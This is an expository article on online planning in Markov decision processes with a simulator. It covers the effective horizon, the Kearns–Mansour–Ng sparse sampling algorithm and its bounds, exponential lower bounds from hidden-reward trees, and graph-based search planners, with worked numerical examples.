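# Online planning with a simulator: sparse look-ahead trees, UCT, and when planning time can be polynomial in the effective horizon

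## Planning from one state with a simulator

Online planning is the problem of choosing a good action for the current state using a model of what may follow. After the action leads to a new state, the computation starts afresh from there. A car's navigation system similarly works out a route from the car's current position instead of storing a route from every address in the country. In much of the theory, the model is a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a possible next state.

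An online planner need not look at the whole set of states, which can be enormous. Szepesvári (2021), in *Large scale learning and planning in reinforcement learning*, puts the number of board positions in Go at 10^172, and lists a robot arm whose state is a point in a continuous 60-dimensional space. But possibilities multiply with every step of look-ahead, and horizons in such problems run from 100 to more than 1,000 steps. Much of the theory of online planning concerns when a planner can look that far ahead with a reasonable amount of computation.

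### Markov decision processes

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). The name dates from the 1950s, when Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian decision process*, studied a recurrence that came out of a problem of replacing industrial equipment. An MDP has S states and A actions. Taking action a in state s yields a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1, and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). These probabilities do not depend on how the process reached s.

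A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy π is a rule that picks an action, possibly at random, in every state. Its value v^π(s) is the expected sum of discounted rewards from s onwards. Since no reward exceeds 1, no value exceeds 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

The optimal value v*(s) is the highest value that any policy attains from s. The optimal action value q*(s,a) is the best that remains attainable after a first action a. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

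v*(s) = max over a of q*(s,a)

q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v*(s′), with the sum running over all next states s′

It rests on the principle of optimality, which Bellman (1954) stated for decision processes in general in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*: whatever the first decision was, the remaining ones must be optimal for the state it led to. A policy that always takes an action with the highest q* is optimal. So to act well in one state, a planner only needs to know the q* values of the A actions there accurately enough to tell a good action from a bad one.

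### What tables cost

The classical way to find v* is value iteration. It starts from v₀ = 0 for all states, puts v₀ into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to get v₁, puts v₁ in to get v₂, and so on. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so after k rounds the error is at most γ^k/(1−γ). A round takes on the order of S²A operations, because it sums over S next states for each of the SA state-action pairs. RL Theory's *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound*, from the lecture notes for a University of Alberta course, gives the details.

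No algorithm can avoid the S²A factor when the input is a table of transition probabilities and the output is a full policy. Chen and Wang (2017), in *Lower Bound On the Computational Complexity of Discounted Markov Decision Problems*, proved that any algorithm, even a randomized one, needs time of order S²A on some MDPs to find a policy within ε of optimal with probability 9/10. The bound holds for every ε up to γ/(4(1−γ)). At γ = 0.9 this limit is 2.25, where values are at most 10, so even a rough answer can require this much time.

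Their proof compares two families of MDPs. In both, a third of the states are good ones, which repeat forever with reward 1, and another third are bad ones, which repeat forever with reward 0. One neutral state has reward 1/2. In each remaining state, one safe action leads to the neutral state, and in the first family every other action leads to some bad state. An MDP in the second family differs at a single state-action pair, which leads to a good state instead. The optimal value at that state is γ/(1−γ), twice what the safe action earns, so a sufficiently accurate algorithm has to tell the two families apart. But the difference is only two entries in an array with on the order of S²A entries, and an algorithm has to read a sizeable part of the array to find them.

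The bound depends on S both because a full policy has S entries and because an algorithm may have to read most of a probability vector of length S to find out where one action leads. Removing the dependence requires removing both requirements. If the algorithm can draw next states from a simulator at any state and action but must still output a full policy, it needs about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) draws, up to logarithmic factors, and Jamieson's *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model* gives a lower bound of the same order. If the algorithm has to produce an action for only one state but must work from a table of transition probabilities, it may still have to search A vectors of length S.

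Chen and Wang's lower bound drops from S²A to the order of SA/ε, for fixed γ, when the table lists cumulative probabilities, which make it easy to draw a random next state. They conjectured that an MDP becomes easier to solve once an algorithm can simulate it.

### One action at a time

Bellman attributed the large amount of computation that planning requires to "a demand for too much information". He was criticizing the practice of comparing complete sequences of decisions, and he proposed instead a rule that gives the decision for whatever state the process is in. Online planning goes a step further by computing the decision for only the current state, when the process gets there, without ever writing down the whole rule.

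Control engineers also arrived at this arrangement, which they call receding-horizon control. *Approximate Receding Horizon Approach for Markov Decision Processes* (2001) describes a controller that solves a problem of fixed finite length at each decision time, takes the first action of the solution, and solves again from the new state. In *Error bounds for rolling horizon policies in discrete-time Markov control processes* (1990), Hernandez-Lerma and Lasserre gave conditions under which the reward of such a policy converges geometrically to the optimum as the horizon grows. In artificial intelligence, Andrew Barto, Steven Bradtke and Satinder Singh brought dynamic programming into real-time control with *Learning to act using real-time dynamic-programming* (1995). Their algorithm looks one step ahead from the current state instead of sweeping through the whole state space.

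Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, combined this view of planning with a simulator, which they called a generative model. Given a state-action pair (s,a), the simulator returns the reward and a next state drawn at random from P(·|s,a). The planner doesn't see the probabilities, as it would with a table, but it can try an action, go back, and try another, which it can't do when learning from experience in the world.

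An online planner, in the definition of RL Theory's *Online Planning*, takes a state and access to a simulator, makes finitely many queries, and returns one action. Calling the planner afresh in every state defines a policy, the planner's induced policy π, even though nobody ever writes π out. The planner is good at accuracy ε if, in every MDP, its induced policy is ε-optimal:

v^π(s) ≥ v*(s) − ε for every state s

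The condition covers all states because the planner has to perform well in any state it reaches. Small mistakes also add up. RL Theory's second lecture on *online planning* shows that if every action the planner returns has a q* within e of the best, the induced policy can still lose up to e/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, a total loss of at most 0.1 allows each action to lose no more than 0.001. A planner that relies on random samples will also sometimes fail outright. If it fails with probability ζ at each state, the loss bound grows by at most 2ζ/(1−γ)², so failures are tolerable if they are rare enough.

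The usual measure of effort is the query cost, which is the number of simulator calls the planner makes per decision in the worst case over all MDPs and starting states. Running time is at least as large because it also includes the planner's own arithmetic.

RL Theory distinguishes three modes of access to a simulator. With global access, the planner knows how many states there are and can query any of them. With local access, it can query only the starting state and states that earlier queries have returned. With online access, the simulator keeps a single internal state, which the planner can either move forward by choosing an action or reset to the start. For example, a video-game emulator provides local access if it can save and reload the game at any point, and online access if it can only restart the game. Local access is usually easy to build because it only requires storing states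 that the simulator has already produced. A planner designed for online access also runs under the other two modes, but a planner that needs global access can't be used with a simulator whose states can't be enumerated.

### The effective horizon

An MDP of this kind runs forever, and a planner has to stop looking ahead somewhere. Discounting tells it where. Suppose it ignores all rewards after the first k steps. Each of those rewards is at most 1, and their weights are γ^k, γ^(k+1) and so on, so what it ignores adds up to at most

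γ^k + γ^(k+1) + γ^(k+2) + … = γ^k/(1−γ)

Setting this tail to be no larger than ε and solving for k gives the effective horizon

H = ln(1/(ε(1−γ))) / ln(1/γ), rounded up

For γ close to 1, ln(1/γ) is nearly 1−γ, which gives the more familiar form H ≈ ln(1/(ε(1−γ)))/(1−γ).

At ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the numerator is ln 100 ≈ 4.605 and the denominator is about 0.1054, so H = 44. At γ = 0.99, they are ln 1000 ≈ 6.908 and about 0.01005, so H = 688. Bringing γ ten times closer to 1 thus makes the horizon more than ten times as long. Reducing ε has a smaller effect because ε sits inside a logarithm. At ε = 0.01, the two horizons rise only to 66 and 917.

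An error of ε = 0.1 is a stricter demand at γ = 0.99, where values can reach 100, than at γ = 0.9, where they can reach only 10. But if the error allowed is 1 per cent of the largest possible value in both cases, the horizon is still much longer at γ = 0.99, at 459 compared with 44.

### The full look-ahead tree

Value iteration computes v₁, v₂ and so on for all states at once. The same calculation also works backwards from one state, as a recursion. Let q_k(s,a) be the best expected discounted reward over k steps that begin with action a in state s. Then

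q₀(s,a) = 0

q_k(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max over a′ of q_(k−1)(s′,a′)

To choose an action in the current state s₀, the planner computes q_H(s₀,a) for every action a and takes the one with the largest value. Each evaluation requires evaluations one level down, at the possible next states, until k reaches 0.

Bellman's gold-mining problem shows how looking further ahead can change the best first action. Two mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, hold known amounts of gold, and the owner has one machine. Each run either extracts a fixed share of the gold in a mine or permanently ruins the machine. Suppose Anaconda holds 1 unit and Bonanza 0.6, a successful run extracts half of the gold in the mine, and runs succeed with probability 0.5 in Anaconda and 0.8 in Bonanza. Looking one step ahead, Anaconda is better, with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 expected units against 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. With two steps and γ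 = 0.9, starting in Bonanza is better because the machine is more likely to survive for the second run. Anaconda first is worth 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.358, since Bonanza is then the better second choice, and Bonanza first is worth 0.24 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.42. The state includes two real numbers, so a table can't list every state, but the two-step calculation visits only a few.

The recursion forms a tree, called the full look-ahead tree, with the current state at its root. Each state branches into the available actions, and each action branches into the states it may lead to. In a deterministic MDP, each action has exactly one successor, which a single simulator call finds. Each state then has A branches, so exploring the tree to depth H takes A + A² + … + A^H calls, which is on the order of A^H. This count does not depend on the number of states S, which could even be infinite.

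In a stochastic MDP an action may lead to any of the S states, so the recursion takes on the order of (AS)^H operations, far more than value iteration on a table. Even with two actions and ten possible successors for each, a recursion 44 levels deep takes on the order of 20^44, or about 1.8 × 10^57, operations. The sum over next states makes the count this large, so Kearns and colleagues replaced it with an average over a modest number of sampled successors.

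Sampling does not reduce the tree's exponential growth with depth, which makes planning impractical even in deterministic problems. With two actions and γ = 0.9, the tree has 2^44 leaves, about 1.76 × 10^13. At a million simulator calls per second, reaching each leaf once to choose a single action would take about 200 days. With γ = 0.99, the tree has 2^688 leaves, about 1.3 × 10^207, more than the number of positions in Go.

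A tree with more leaves than the process has states must repeat some states. A planner can merge copies that occur at the same depth, and Kearns and colleagues point out that the tree then never grows wider than the number of states reachable from the root. This saves computation in a small process, but in a large one it replaces the exponential dependence on H with the dependence on the number of states that online planning is meant to avoid.

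These figures are too low for an ε-optimal policy. They make the ignored tail smaller than ε at one state, but errors in the estimated values accumulate over the steps. Acting greedily on values that are off by e can lose up to 2γe/(1−γ), by the bound in RL Theory. Keeping that loss below 0.1 raises the number of rounds of value iteration from 44 to 72 at γ = 0.9, and from 688 to 1,214 at γ = 0.99. The difference is a logarithmic factor in H, but it matters when it appears in an exponent.

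### Why polynomial time in the horizon

According to Szepesvári, planning in general MDPs requires computation that is either exponential in H or at least linear in SA. Both are a problem when H and SA are large. He therefore requires a practical algorithm to run in time polynomial in H, A, 1/ε and d, regardless of the number of states. Here d is the number of features, which are numerical descriptions of a state that the planner receives as extra information.

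Planning time is polynomial in H if some fixed power of H bounds it when the other quantities are held constant. For ε = 0.1, the table compares the number of leaves in a two-action tree with a planning time of 2H³, a made-up but typical polynomial.

| γ | H | 2^H | 2H³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 32 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 1.8 × 10^13 | 170,368 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 1.3 × 10^207 | 6.5 × 10^8 |

For a short horizon, the tree needs fewer simulator calls than the polynomial planner, and brute force is sensible. At a million calls per second, the polynomial planner takes a fraction of a second at H = 44 and about eleven minutes at H = 688. Polynomial planners can still be slow. If this one needed H⁷ calls instead of 2H³, it would make about 7 × 10^19 calls at H = 688. But for long horizons, a planner that needs exponentially many calls is impractical on any hardware.

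A usable planner has to run in time polynomial in the effective horizon H, but Kearns and colleagues proved that in some MDPs every near-optimal planner with access only to a simulator makes exponentially many calls to it. A planner can therefore be polynomial in H only on a narrower class of MDPs, or with information beyond what the simulator returns.

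## 1999: sparse sampling trees

At the 1999 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Kearns and colleagues presented a planner whose running time does not depend on the number of states, even when actions have random outcomes. Their method, sparse sampling, builds a look-ahead tree by drawing m next states from the simulator for each action at each node. With A actions, a node therefore has Am children, whether an action can lead to ten states or to infinitely many.

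### The algorithm

Two functions call each other. The first estimates the q* values of a state from the values of sampled next states, and the second returns the largest of those estimates as the value of the state. The argument h is the number of levels remaining.

```
estimate_q(h, s):
    if h = 0, return 0 for every action
    for each action a:
        call the simulator m times at (s, a)
        to get r(s, a) and next states s_1, ..., s_m
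        q[a] = r(s, a) + γ × average of estimate_v(h − 1, s_i)
    return q

estimate_v(h, s):
    return the largest entry of estimate_q(h, s)

plan(s_0):
    return the action with the largest entry of estimate_q(H, s_0)
```

For a run by hand, take a process with two actions, left and right, and γ = 0.9. In the starting state, left earns 0.4 and leads to state x or state y with equal probability. Right earns 0.1 and leads to z with probability 3/4 and to x with probability 1/4. The next states have these rewards:

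| State | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 0 |
| y | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| z | 1 | 0.3 |

With m = 2 and depth 2, the planner draws two next states for each action. Suppose left produces x and y, and right produces z twice. At each of these four nodes the planner again tries both actions twice, but the states it reaches there are leaves with value 0. The value of a node is then simply its larger reward, which is 0.2 for x, 0.6 for y and 1 for z. The estimates at the root are

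left: 0.4 + 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.76

right: 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 + 1)/2 = 1.00

and the planner goes right. This is the correct choice, since the exact two-step values are 0.76 and 0.82. The estimate for right is too high because neither draw happened to be x. Had the planner drawn z and x, it would have valued right at only 0.64 and gone left. Over all possible draws it picks the wrong action with probability 11/32, about a third of the time.

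The run takes 4 simulator calls at the root and 4 at each of the four nodes below, 20 in all. In general, the count is Am + (Am)² + … + (Am)^H. The proof must show how large to make m and H for the planner to choose well in any MDP.

### Why a few samples are enough

Consider one state-action pair, and suppose for the moment that the planner knows the true value v* of every next state it draws. It would then estimate q*(s,a) as

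r(s,a) + γ × (v*(s₁) + … + v*(s_m))/m

and the only error would come from averaging over a sample. Hoeffding's inequality limits this error. For m independent draws of a quantity between 0 and 1/(1−γ), the average misses the true mean by more than a tolerance λ with probability at most

2 exp(−2λ²(1−γ)²m)

The number of states does not appear in this formula because the planner only needs to estimate the mean of v* over the next states, not the probability of each state. Suppose an action leads to each of a million states with equal probability, and γ = 0.9, so that values lie between 0 and 10. A thousand draws miss at least 99.9 per cent of the states, so they give a very poor estimate of the next-state distribution. But with probability 95 per cent, the average of v* over those draws is within 0.43 of the true mean, and this would also hold with infinitely many states.

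The inequality applies because v* doesn't depend on the draws. It can fail for a function chosen afterwards. For example, if a function equals 10 on exactly the sampled states and 0 everywhere else, its sample average is 10 but its true mean is at most 0.01.

Shen's student report, *Theoretical Analysis of A Sparse Sampling Algorithm*, reworks the proof line by line. Shen noticed that Kearns and colleagues omit the leading factor 2 and write the bound as exp(−λ²(1−γ)²m). With rewards between 0 and 1, their bound still holds whenever it is below one half, because their exponent is only half as large as Hoeffding's inequality permits.

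### How errors build up from the leaves

The planner does not know v*, of course. It uses estimates from the level below, which have errors of their own. Let α(n) be a bound on the error of an estimate with n levels beneath it. At a leaf the estimate is 0 and the true value may be as high as 1/(1−γ), so α(0) = 1/(1−γ). One level up, sampling contributes an error of at most λ, the estimates for the next states contribute at most α(n), and discounting shrinks the sum:

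α(n+1) = γ(λ + α(n))

Taking the largest of several estimates adds no further error, because a maximum is never off by more than the worst of its entries. Over H levels the recursion gives

α(H) = λ(γ + γ² + … + γ^H) + γ^H/(1−γ)

The first part stays below γλ/(1−γ) however deep the tree is. The second part is the tail of ignored rewards, and it drops to λ or less once H reaches the effective horizon for accuracy λ. The estimates at the root are then within λ/(1−γ) of the true q* values.

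### Counting nodes instead of states

This calculation requires every average in the tree to be within λ of its mean. The probability that at least one of them fails is no more than the sum of their separate failure probabilities, a rule known as the union bound. Summing over all SA state-action pairs would make m grow with the logarithm of S, and no finite m would be enough for an infinite state space. But the planner computes at most (Am)^H averages, so the failure probability is at most

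(Am)^H × exp(−λ²(1−γ)²m)

The first factor is very large, but the second falls exponentially in m. To keep the product small, m only has to grow in proportion to H ln(Am), the logarithm of the first factor.

However, the states in the tree are themselves random, and the union bound doesn't hold for events picked at random. If each of a million states has one chance in a thousand of a bad average, about a thousand will have one, and a procedure that searched for them could fill a small tree with only those states. RL Theory treats this remaining difficulty in detail.

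Sparse sampling can't do this, because it fixes the state at a node before drawing any next states from it. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to the new draws, whatever happened earlier in the run. The sum can then run over positions in the tree (the first node the planner visits, the second, and so on), whose number is known before the run starts.

RL Theory analyses a variant that stores the m next states sampled for each state-action pair and reuses them if the state recurs in the tree. The same argument works when applied to the first visit to each state. But RL Theory advises against keeping the samples for the next call to the planner, because the proof needs fresh ones for each call. With old samples, a state that the planner misjudged through bad luck would stay misjudged at every later visit.

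### From good estimates to a good policy

The action that looks best can be worse than the true best by up to twice the estimation error, since the planner may overrate the first and underrate the second. If estimates are within λ/(1−γ) of the true values, each decision therefore loses at most 2λ/(1−γ). The width m is large enough to keep the probability that an average misses its error bound below λ, and such misses add at most another 2λ/(1−γ) to the expected loss per decision. The discounted sum of these losses over all steps is at most 4λ/(1−γ)², which equals ε if λ = ε(1−γ)²/4.

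Kearns and colleagues reach the same total because two inaccuracies cancel. They round the estimation error up to 2λ/(1−γ), twice what the recursion gives, and then omit the doubling that comes from choosing the action that looks best. Their constants are therefore correct.

Their theorem says that sparse sampling induces an ε-optimal policy in every MDP with A actions if it uses

λ = ε(1−γ)²/4

H = ln(1/(λ(1−γ))) / ln(1/γ), rounded up

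m = [2H ln(AH/(λ²(1−γ)²)) + ln(1/λ)] / (λ²(1−γ)²)

and that its running time is then of order (Am)^H. The depth H is the effective horizon for the stricter accuracy λ. Apart from H and the logarithms, the width m grows as 1/(ε²(1−γ)⁶), so ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times the samples at every node. For a fixed γ, the whole cost grows faster than any power of 1/ε, because both the base m and the exponent H rise as ε falls.

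### What the bound means in numbers

Take γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and A = 2. Values can reach 10, so the policy may lose up to a tenth of the largest possible value. The formulas give

λ = 0.0025

H = 79

m ≈ 5.5 × 10^10

(Am)^H ≈ (1.1 × 10^11)^79 ≈ 10^872

The last figure is the number of simulator calls for one decision. It would be the same for an infinite state space, but not depending on the number of states helps very little when that number is finite. With global access to the simulator, a full policy needs roughly SA/((1−γ)³ε²) draws, which is only 2,000 per state here. That is fewer calls than sparse sampling needs for a single decision, unless the process has more than about 10^860 states.

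The algorithm also cannot stop early. With these settings it makes 10^872 calls in every MDP with two actions, even when one action is plainly better from the start. Jonsson, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity*, call sparse sampling "very inefficient in practice" because it does not adapt its choice of actions to earlier samples.

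A good decision may need far fewer calls than this figure. Most of the figure comes from the width, since a tree of the same depth with a single next state per action has only 2^79, or about 6 × 10^23, leaves. The width is so large because the proof covers the worst possible MDP and requires every average in the tree to be accurate at once, even those near the leaves, which hardly affect the root. Using the constants in RL Theory changes the figure by hundreds of orders of magnitude, with a depth of 61 and about 10^670 calls giving the same guarantee. The algorithm may well choose good actions with a far smaller m and H, but the theorem then no longer guarantees it.

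### Thinner sampling and better leaves

Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the number of simulator calls. One is to sample less at deeper levels. An error at depth i reaches the root with weight γ^i, so errors there can be 1/γ^i times as large. Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, γ^(2i)·m samples per action are enough at depth i. In the worked case, the number of samples per action falls from 5.5 × 10^10 at the root to about 4,000 at the lowest level. This reduces the total number of calls from 10^872 to about 10^590.

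Kearns and colleagues describe the new running time as the square root of the old one, which would be 10^436. This is true only if one ignores the number of actions and the logarithms in m. Thinning reduces the factor 1/(λ²(1−γ)²) to its square root, from 4,000² to roughly 4,000 per level. It does not change the logarithmic factor, which is about 3,400 here and so matters just as much. With thinning, all 79 levels contribute equally to the sampling error at the root, which can be about eight times as large as before. None of the thinning schemes they tried made the running time polynomial in 1/ε.

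If the planner has a rough estimate of the value function, it can also reduce computation by starting the recursion at the leaves from that estimate instead of from 0. The initial error α(0) is then the largest error of the estimate. In the worked case, 0 could be off by 10. If the estimate is within 0.1 of v* everywhere, a depth of 36 is enough, and the count falls to about 10^385. The required depth falls only logarithmically as the leaf error shrinks. Each halving of the error removes between six and seven levels at γ = 0.9, and about 69 at γ = 0.99. Later systems learn such estimates from data.

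To fix the computing time instead of the accuracy, a user can start with a large ε and repeat the search with smaller values until time runs out. Reducing ε increases both m and H.

### Merging repeated states

The largest saving comes from merging copies of a state at the same depth, as in the full look-ahead tree. Merging needs some care in a randomized algorithm, because two copies that used to have independent errors now share one. Kearns and colleagues report that merging preserves the algorithm's important properties.

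If only N₀ states are reachable from the starting state, the merged tree has at most about N₀H nodes. Each node takes Am simulator calls, so the planner makes at most about N₀HAm calls. The width m is polynomial in 1/(1−γ) and 1/ε, apart from logarithms, so for a fixed N₀ the number of calls is polynomial in the horizon. MDPs with few reachable states were the first class for which sparse sampling avoided an exponential number of calls. The planner doesn't need a list of these states in advance because it finds them through local access, and the rest of the state space can be infinite.

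With N₀ = 1,000, the worked case requires about 9 × 10^15 calls instead of 10^872. The width m can also shrink, because the union bound now covers only 158,000 averages. By Hoeffding's inequality, m ≈ 1.5 × 10^8 is enough, which brings the total to about 2.4 × 10^13 calls. At a million calls per second, that still takes nine months, nearly all of it due to the strict tolerance λ.

Merging also helps when branches never meet, if each action has only a few possible next states. With at most B next states per action, many of the m draws coincide, and a node has at most BA distinct children. For problems of H steps without discounting, Jonsson and colleagues show that the number of calls is of order H⁵(BA)^H/ε², up to logarithmic factors. In the worked case with B = 2, merging reduces the count from 10^872 to about 10^58. The number of calls is still exponential in H, but the accuracy no longer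 affects the branching factor, and for a fixed γ the number of calls becomes polynomial in 1/ε.

### From search trees to search graphs

Later planners replace the tree with a graph in which each state has a single node, however many paths lead to it. Leurent and Maillard (2020) analysed such a planner for deterministic MDPs in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search*. It stores a lower and an upper bound on the value of every state it has found. From the root, it repeatedly follows the action with the highest upper bound to an unexplored state, where it tries every action. New information about a state immediately tightens the bounds along every path through it, whereas a tree planner would have to explore the state again in each branch.

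They compare the graph with a tree using the effective branching factor κ, the growth rate, per level of depth, of the number of nodes that could still belong to a near-optimal plan. After n simulator calls, the loss from the recommended first action shrinks roughly as n^(−ln(1/γ)/ln κ), so it shrinks faster when κ is smaller. The graph planner has the same guarantee with κ replaced by κ∞, which is never larger. In an example with three states and A actions, the tree has κ = A − 1 while the graph has κ∞ = 1, so the number of candidates in the graph doesn't grow exponentially with depth. They expect large gains where actions cancel out, like a step left and a step right, or where the order of actions doesn't matter.

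Their grid experiment shows the effect. An agent starts at (0,0) with a budget of 5,460 calls, can move in four directions, and finds rewards only within a distance of 5 from a goal at (10,10). Until it sees a reward, the tree planner explores level by level. It uses up the budget at depth six, since 4 + 4² + … + 4⁶ = 5,460, and is still well short of any reward. But at most 421 cells lie within 14 moves of the start, so trying every action in all of them takes at most 1,684 calls. The graph planner found the goal and used the rest of its budget there.

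Leurent and Maillard have no theorem for stochastic MDPs, but they tested a stochastic version of their algorithm on a sailing problem with eight directions and a randomly changing wind. They used the rate at which the loss declined over 500 simulations to estimate an effective branching factor of about 1.2 for graph search and 3.6 for four tree planners.

*Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (Tran, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gave a convergence proof for stochastic MDPs. Like Kearns and colleagues, its planner merges copies of a state only if they occur at the same depth, so the graph has at most S(H+1) nodes. For a fixed H, the error in the root's estimated H-step value falls in proportion to 1/√n after n simulated episodes. The theorem does not specify how the constant factor in this rate grows with H, so it does not establish that planning time is polynomial in the horizon.

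A planner can compute the wrong values if it merges copies of a state from different depths. Suppose a state has one action, which earns 1 and returns to the same state, with γ = 1/2, a horizon of two steps and leaves of value 0. The two-step value is 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, and the one-step value is 1. If both depths share one running average q, half of the updates contribute 1 and the other half contribute 1 + q/2. The average therefore converges to the solution of q = (1 + 1 + q/2)/2, which is 4/3, and more simulation does not correct it. The planner of Leurent and Maillard avoids this because its bounds apply to v*, which is the same at every depth.

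In experiments on five stochastic problems, Tran and colleagues found that same-depth merging helped most at small and moderate budgets. A variant that merged across depths was competitive on four but did worse on the fifth.

Recent AI systems for mathematics use the same idea. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a theorem prover for the proof language Lean that treats two proof states as one if their goals, assumptions and variable names agree, which turns its search tree into a graph. *RL4RLA* (2026) describes a system that searches for new linear algebra algorithms by building programs one operation at a time. Inserting operations in different orders often produces the same program, so the system removes unused code and merges programs that match exactly.

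How much merging saves depends on how often states recur. In Go or chess, many orders of moves lead to the same position, but the number of distinct reachable positions still grows very quickly with depth. Merging saves nothing in a process where no two paths meet, like the binary tree that Kearns and colleagues used for their lower bound.

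## Why no planner avoids exponential cost in every MDP

When the paths in an MDP never meet and only one of them gives a reward, a planner can do little except search for that path. Kearns and colleagues used such an MDP to show that every planner, not just their sparse sampling algorithm, needs exponential time on some MDPs. Their MDP is a tree with two actions that gives the reward only once. The version below follows RL Theory, where there can be any number of actions and the reward continues forever.

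### A reward hidden in a tree

Suppose the states of an MDP are the nodes of a tree of depth k. Each non-leaf node has A children, one for each action, and every transition is deterministic. The process stays forever in whichever of the A^k leaves it reaches. One leaf, chosen at random, gives a reward of 1 at every step, and every other state gives 0. The hidden leaf is k steps from the root, so v* at the root is γ^k/(1−γ), and any policy that never reaches that leaf has value 0.

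A simulator call at an inner node returns a reward of 0 and a child, which gives the planner no information about where the reward is. The planner learns something only from a call at a leaf, which shows whether that one leaf has the reward.

Suppose γ^k/(1−γ) is larger than ε. A deterministic planner must then steer the process to the hidden leaf, because missing it loses more than ε. Suppose every leaf the planner queries has reward 0, and it then returns some action at the root. If it left even one leaf under another action unqueried, the reward could be there, and the planner would have made the same calls and the same choice. To be right in every case, it must query all the leaves under the other A − 1 actions, which takes (A−1)A^(k−1) calls, or half of all the leaves when there are two actions.

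### How deep the tree can be

A deeper tree has more leaves, but its hidden reward is worth less at the root. The greatest depth at which the reward is still worth ε is

k = ln(1/(ε(1−γ))) / ln(1/γ), rounded down

This is the formula for H, rounded down instead of up. If the division gives a whole number, the reward is worth exactly ε and the tree has to be one level shallower. RL Theory rounds up here, which breaks the proof. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, rounding up gives a depth of 44, where the reward is worth only 0.097. A planner that never calls the simulator then loses at most 0.097, which is within the allowed error. At depth 43 the reward is worth 0.108, and a deterministic planner with two actions needs at least 2^42 calls, or about 4.4 × 10^12, which would take 51 days per decision at a million calls per second.

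In the original proof by Kearns and colleagues, the leaf gives a reward only once, and that reward is worth γ^k. This limits the tree to 21 levels at γ = 0.9 and 229 at γ = 0.99, instead of 43 and 687. The proof also gives no bound for ε of 1 or more, although an error of 1 is quite small when values can reach 100.

For deterministic MDPs, the full look-ahead tree gives an upper bound that is also exponential, but there is a gap between it and the lower bound. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee for the full tree requires about 72 levels, while the lower bound covers only 43.

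### Planners that use randomness

A randomized planner can guess where the hidden leaf is, and it has to be right only often enough to keep its expected loss within ε. At depth 43 in the example, reaching the leaf 7 per cent of the time would be enough, because the policy may lose 0.1 of the available 0.108.

Making the tree one level shallower repairs the argument. The reward is then worth at least ε/γ, so an ε-optimal policy has to reach the leaf with probability at least 1 − γ. Suppose the planner makes at most n calls per decision. A run from the root to a leaf takes k decisions, so the planner queries at most kn leaves along the way, and the process itself ends in one more. Until one of these is the hidden leaf, the simulator's answers don't depend on where the reward is, so the planner is searching blindly. All leaves are equally likely to be the hidden one, and the chance of reaching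 it is therefore at most (kn + 1)/A^k. It follows that

n ≥ ((1−γ)A^k − 1)/k

Randomness therefore reduces the number of simulator calls by at most a factor polynomial in the horizon. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the tree has 42 levels and a randomized planner needs at least 1.7 × 10^10 calls per decision. At γ = 0.99 it needs about 6 × 10^201.

In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) used Yao's minimax principle to analyze randomized algorithms on the same tree. By this principle, no randomized algorithm does better on its worst input than the best deterministic algorithm does on average over any distribution of inputs. For undiscounted processes of H steps, they showed that finding a policy within 1/2 of optimal with probability 0.9 takes on the order of 2^H sampled paths with two actions, or A^H with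 A actions. The bound holds even if the algorithm knows every transition in advance and only the rewards are unknown. Global access to the simulator therefore doesn't help, because the planner already knows how to reach every leaf and lacks only the rewards that determine which one to choose.

The bound doesn't contradict the results for value iteration, because the tree has at least as many states as leaves. With two actions and 43 levels, the tree has almost 2^44 states.

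### Polynomial in 1/ε and polynomial in H

The quantity A^H is exponential in the horizon, but it grows much more slowly as a function of the accuracy. Substituting the formula for H, without the rounding, gives

A^H = (1/(ε(1−γ)))^(ln A / ln(1/γ))

For a fixed γ, A^H grows as a power of 1/ε. With two actions, the exponent is 6.6 at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99. A planner that makes A^H calls is therefore polynomial in 1/ε, but making ε ten times smaller multiplies the number of calls by about four million at γ = 0.9 and by about 10^69 at γ = 0.99.

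Requiring planning time to be polynomial in H is a different condition, which holds ε fixed and lets γ approach 1. A planning time of A^H fails it because the exponent grows roughly as 1/(1−γ). A guarantee that is polynomial in 1/ε for each fixed γ is weaker, since it doesn't limit how fast planning time grows with the horizon.

Sparse sampling doesn't meet even the weaker condition, because the number of simulator calls it makes grows faster than any power of 1/ε. For a fixed γ, Grill, Domingues and colleagues put this number at (1/ε)^O(log(1/ε)) in *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (2026, first presented in 2019). The look-ahead tree has on the order of ln(1/ε) levels, and each level multiplies the number of calls by up to about 1/ε².

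The table shows all three kinds of growth for two actions. The polynomial 2H³ is the made-up example from the first section, and (1/ε²)^H is a simplified form of the planning time of sparse sampling, without constants.

| γ | ε | H | 2H³ | 2^H | (1/ε²)^H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 44 | 170,368 | 1.8 × 10^13 | 10^88 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 66 | 574,992 | 7.4 × 10^19 | 10^264 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 688 | 6.5 × 10^8 | 1.3 × 10^207 | 10^1376 |
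| 0.99 | 0.01 | 917 | 1.5 × 10^9 | 1.1 × 10^276 | 10^3668 |

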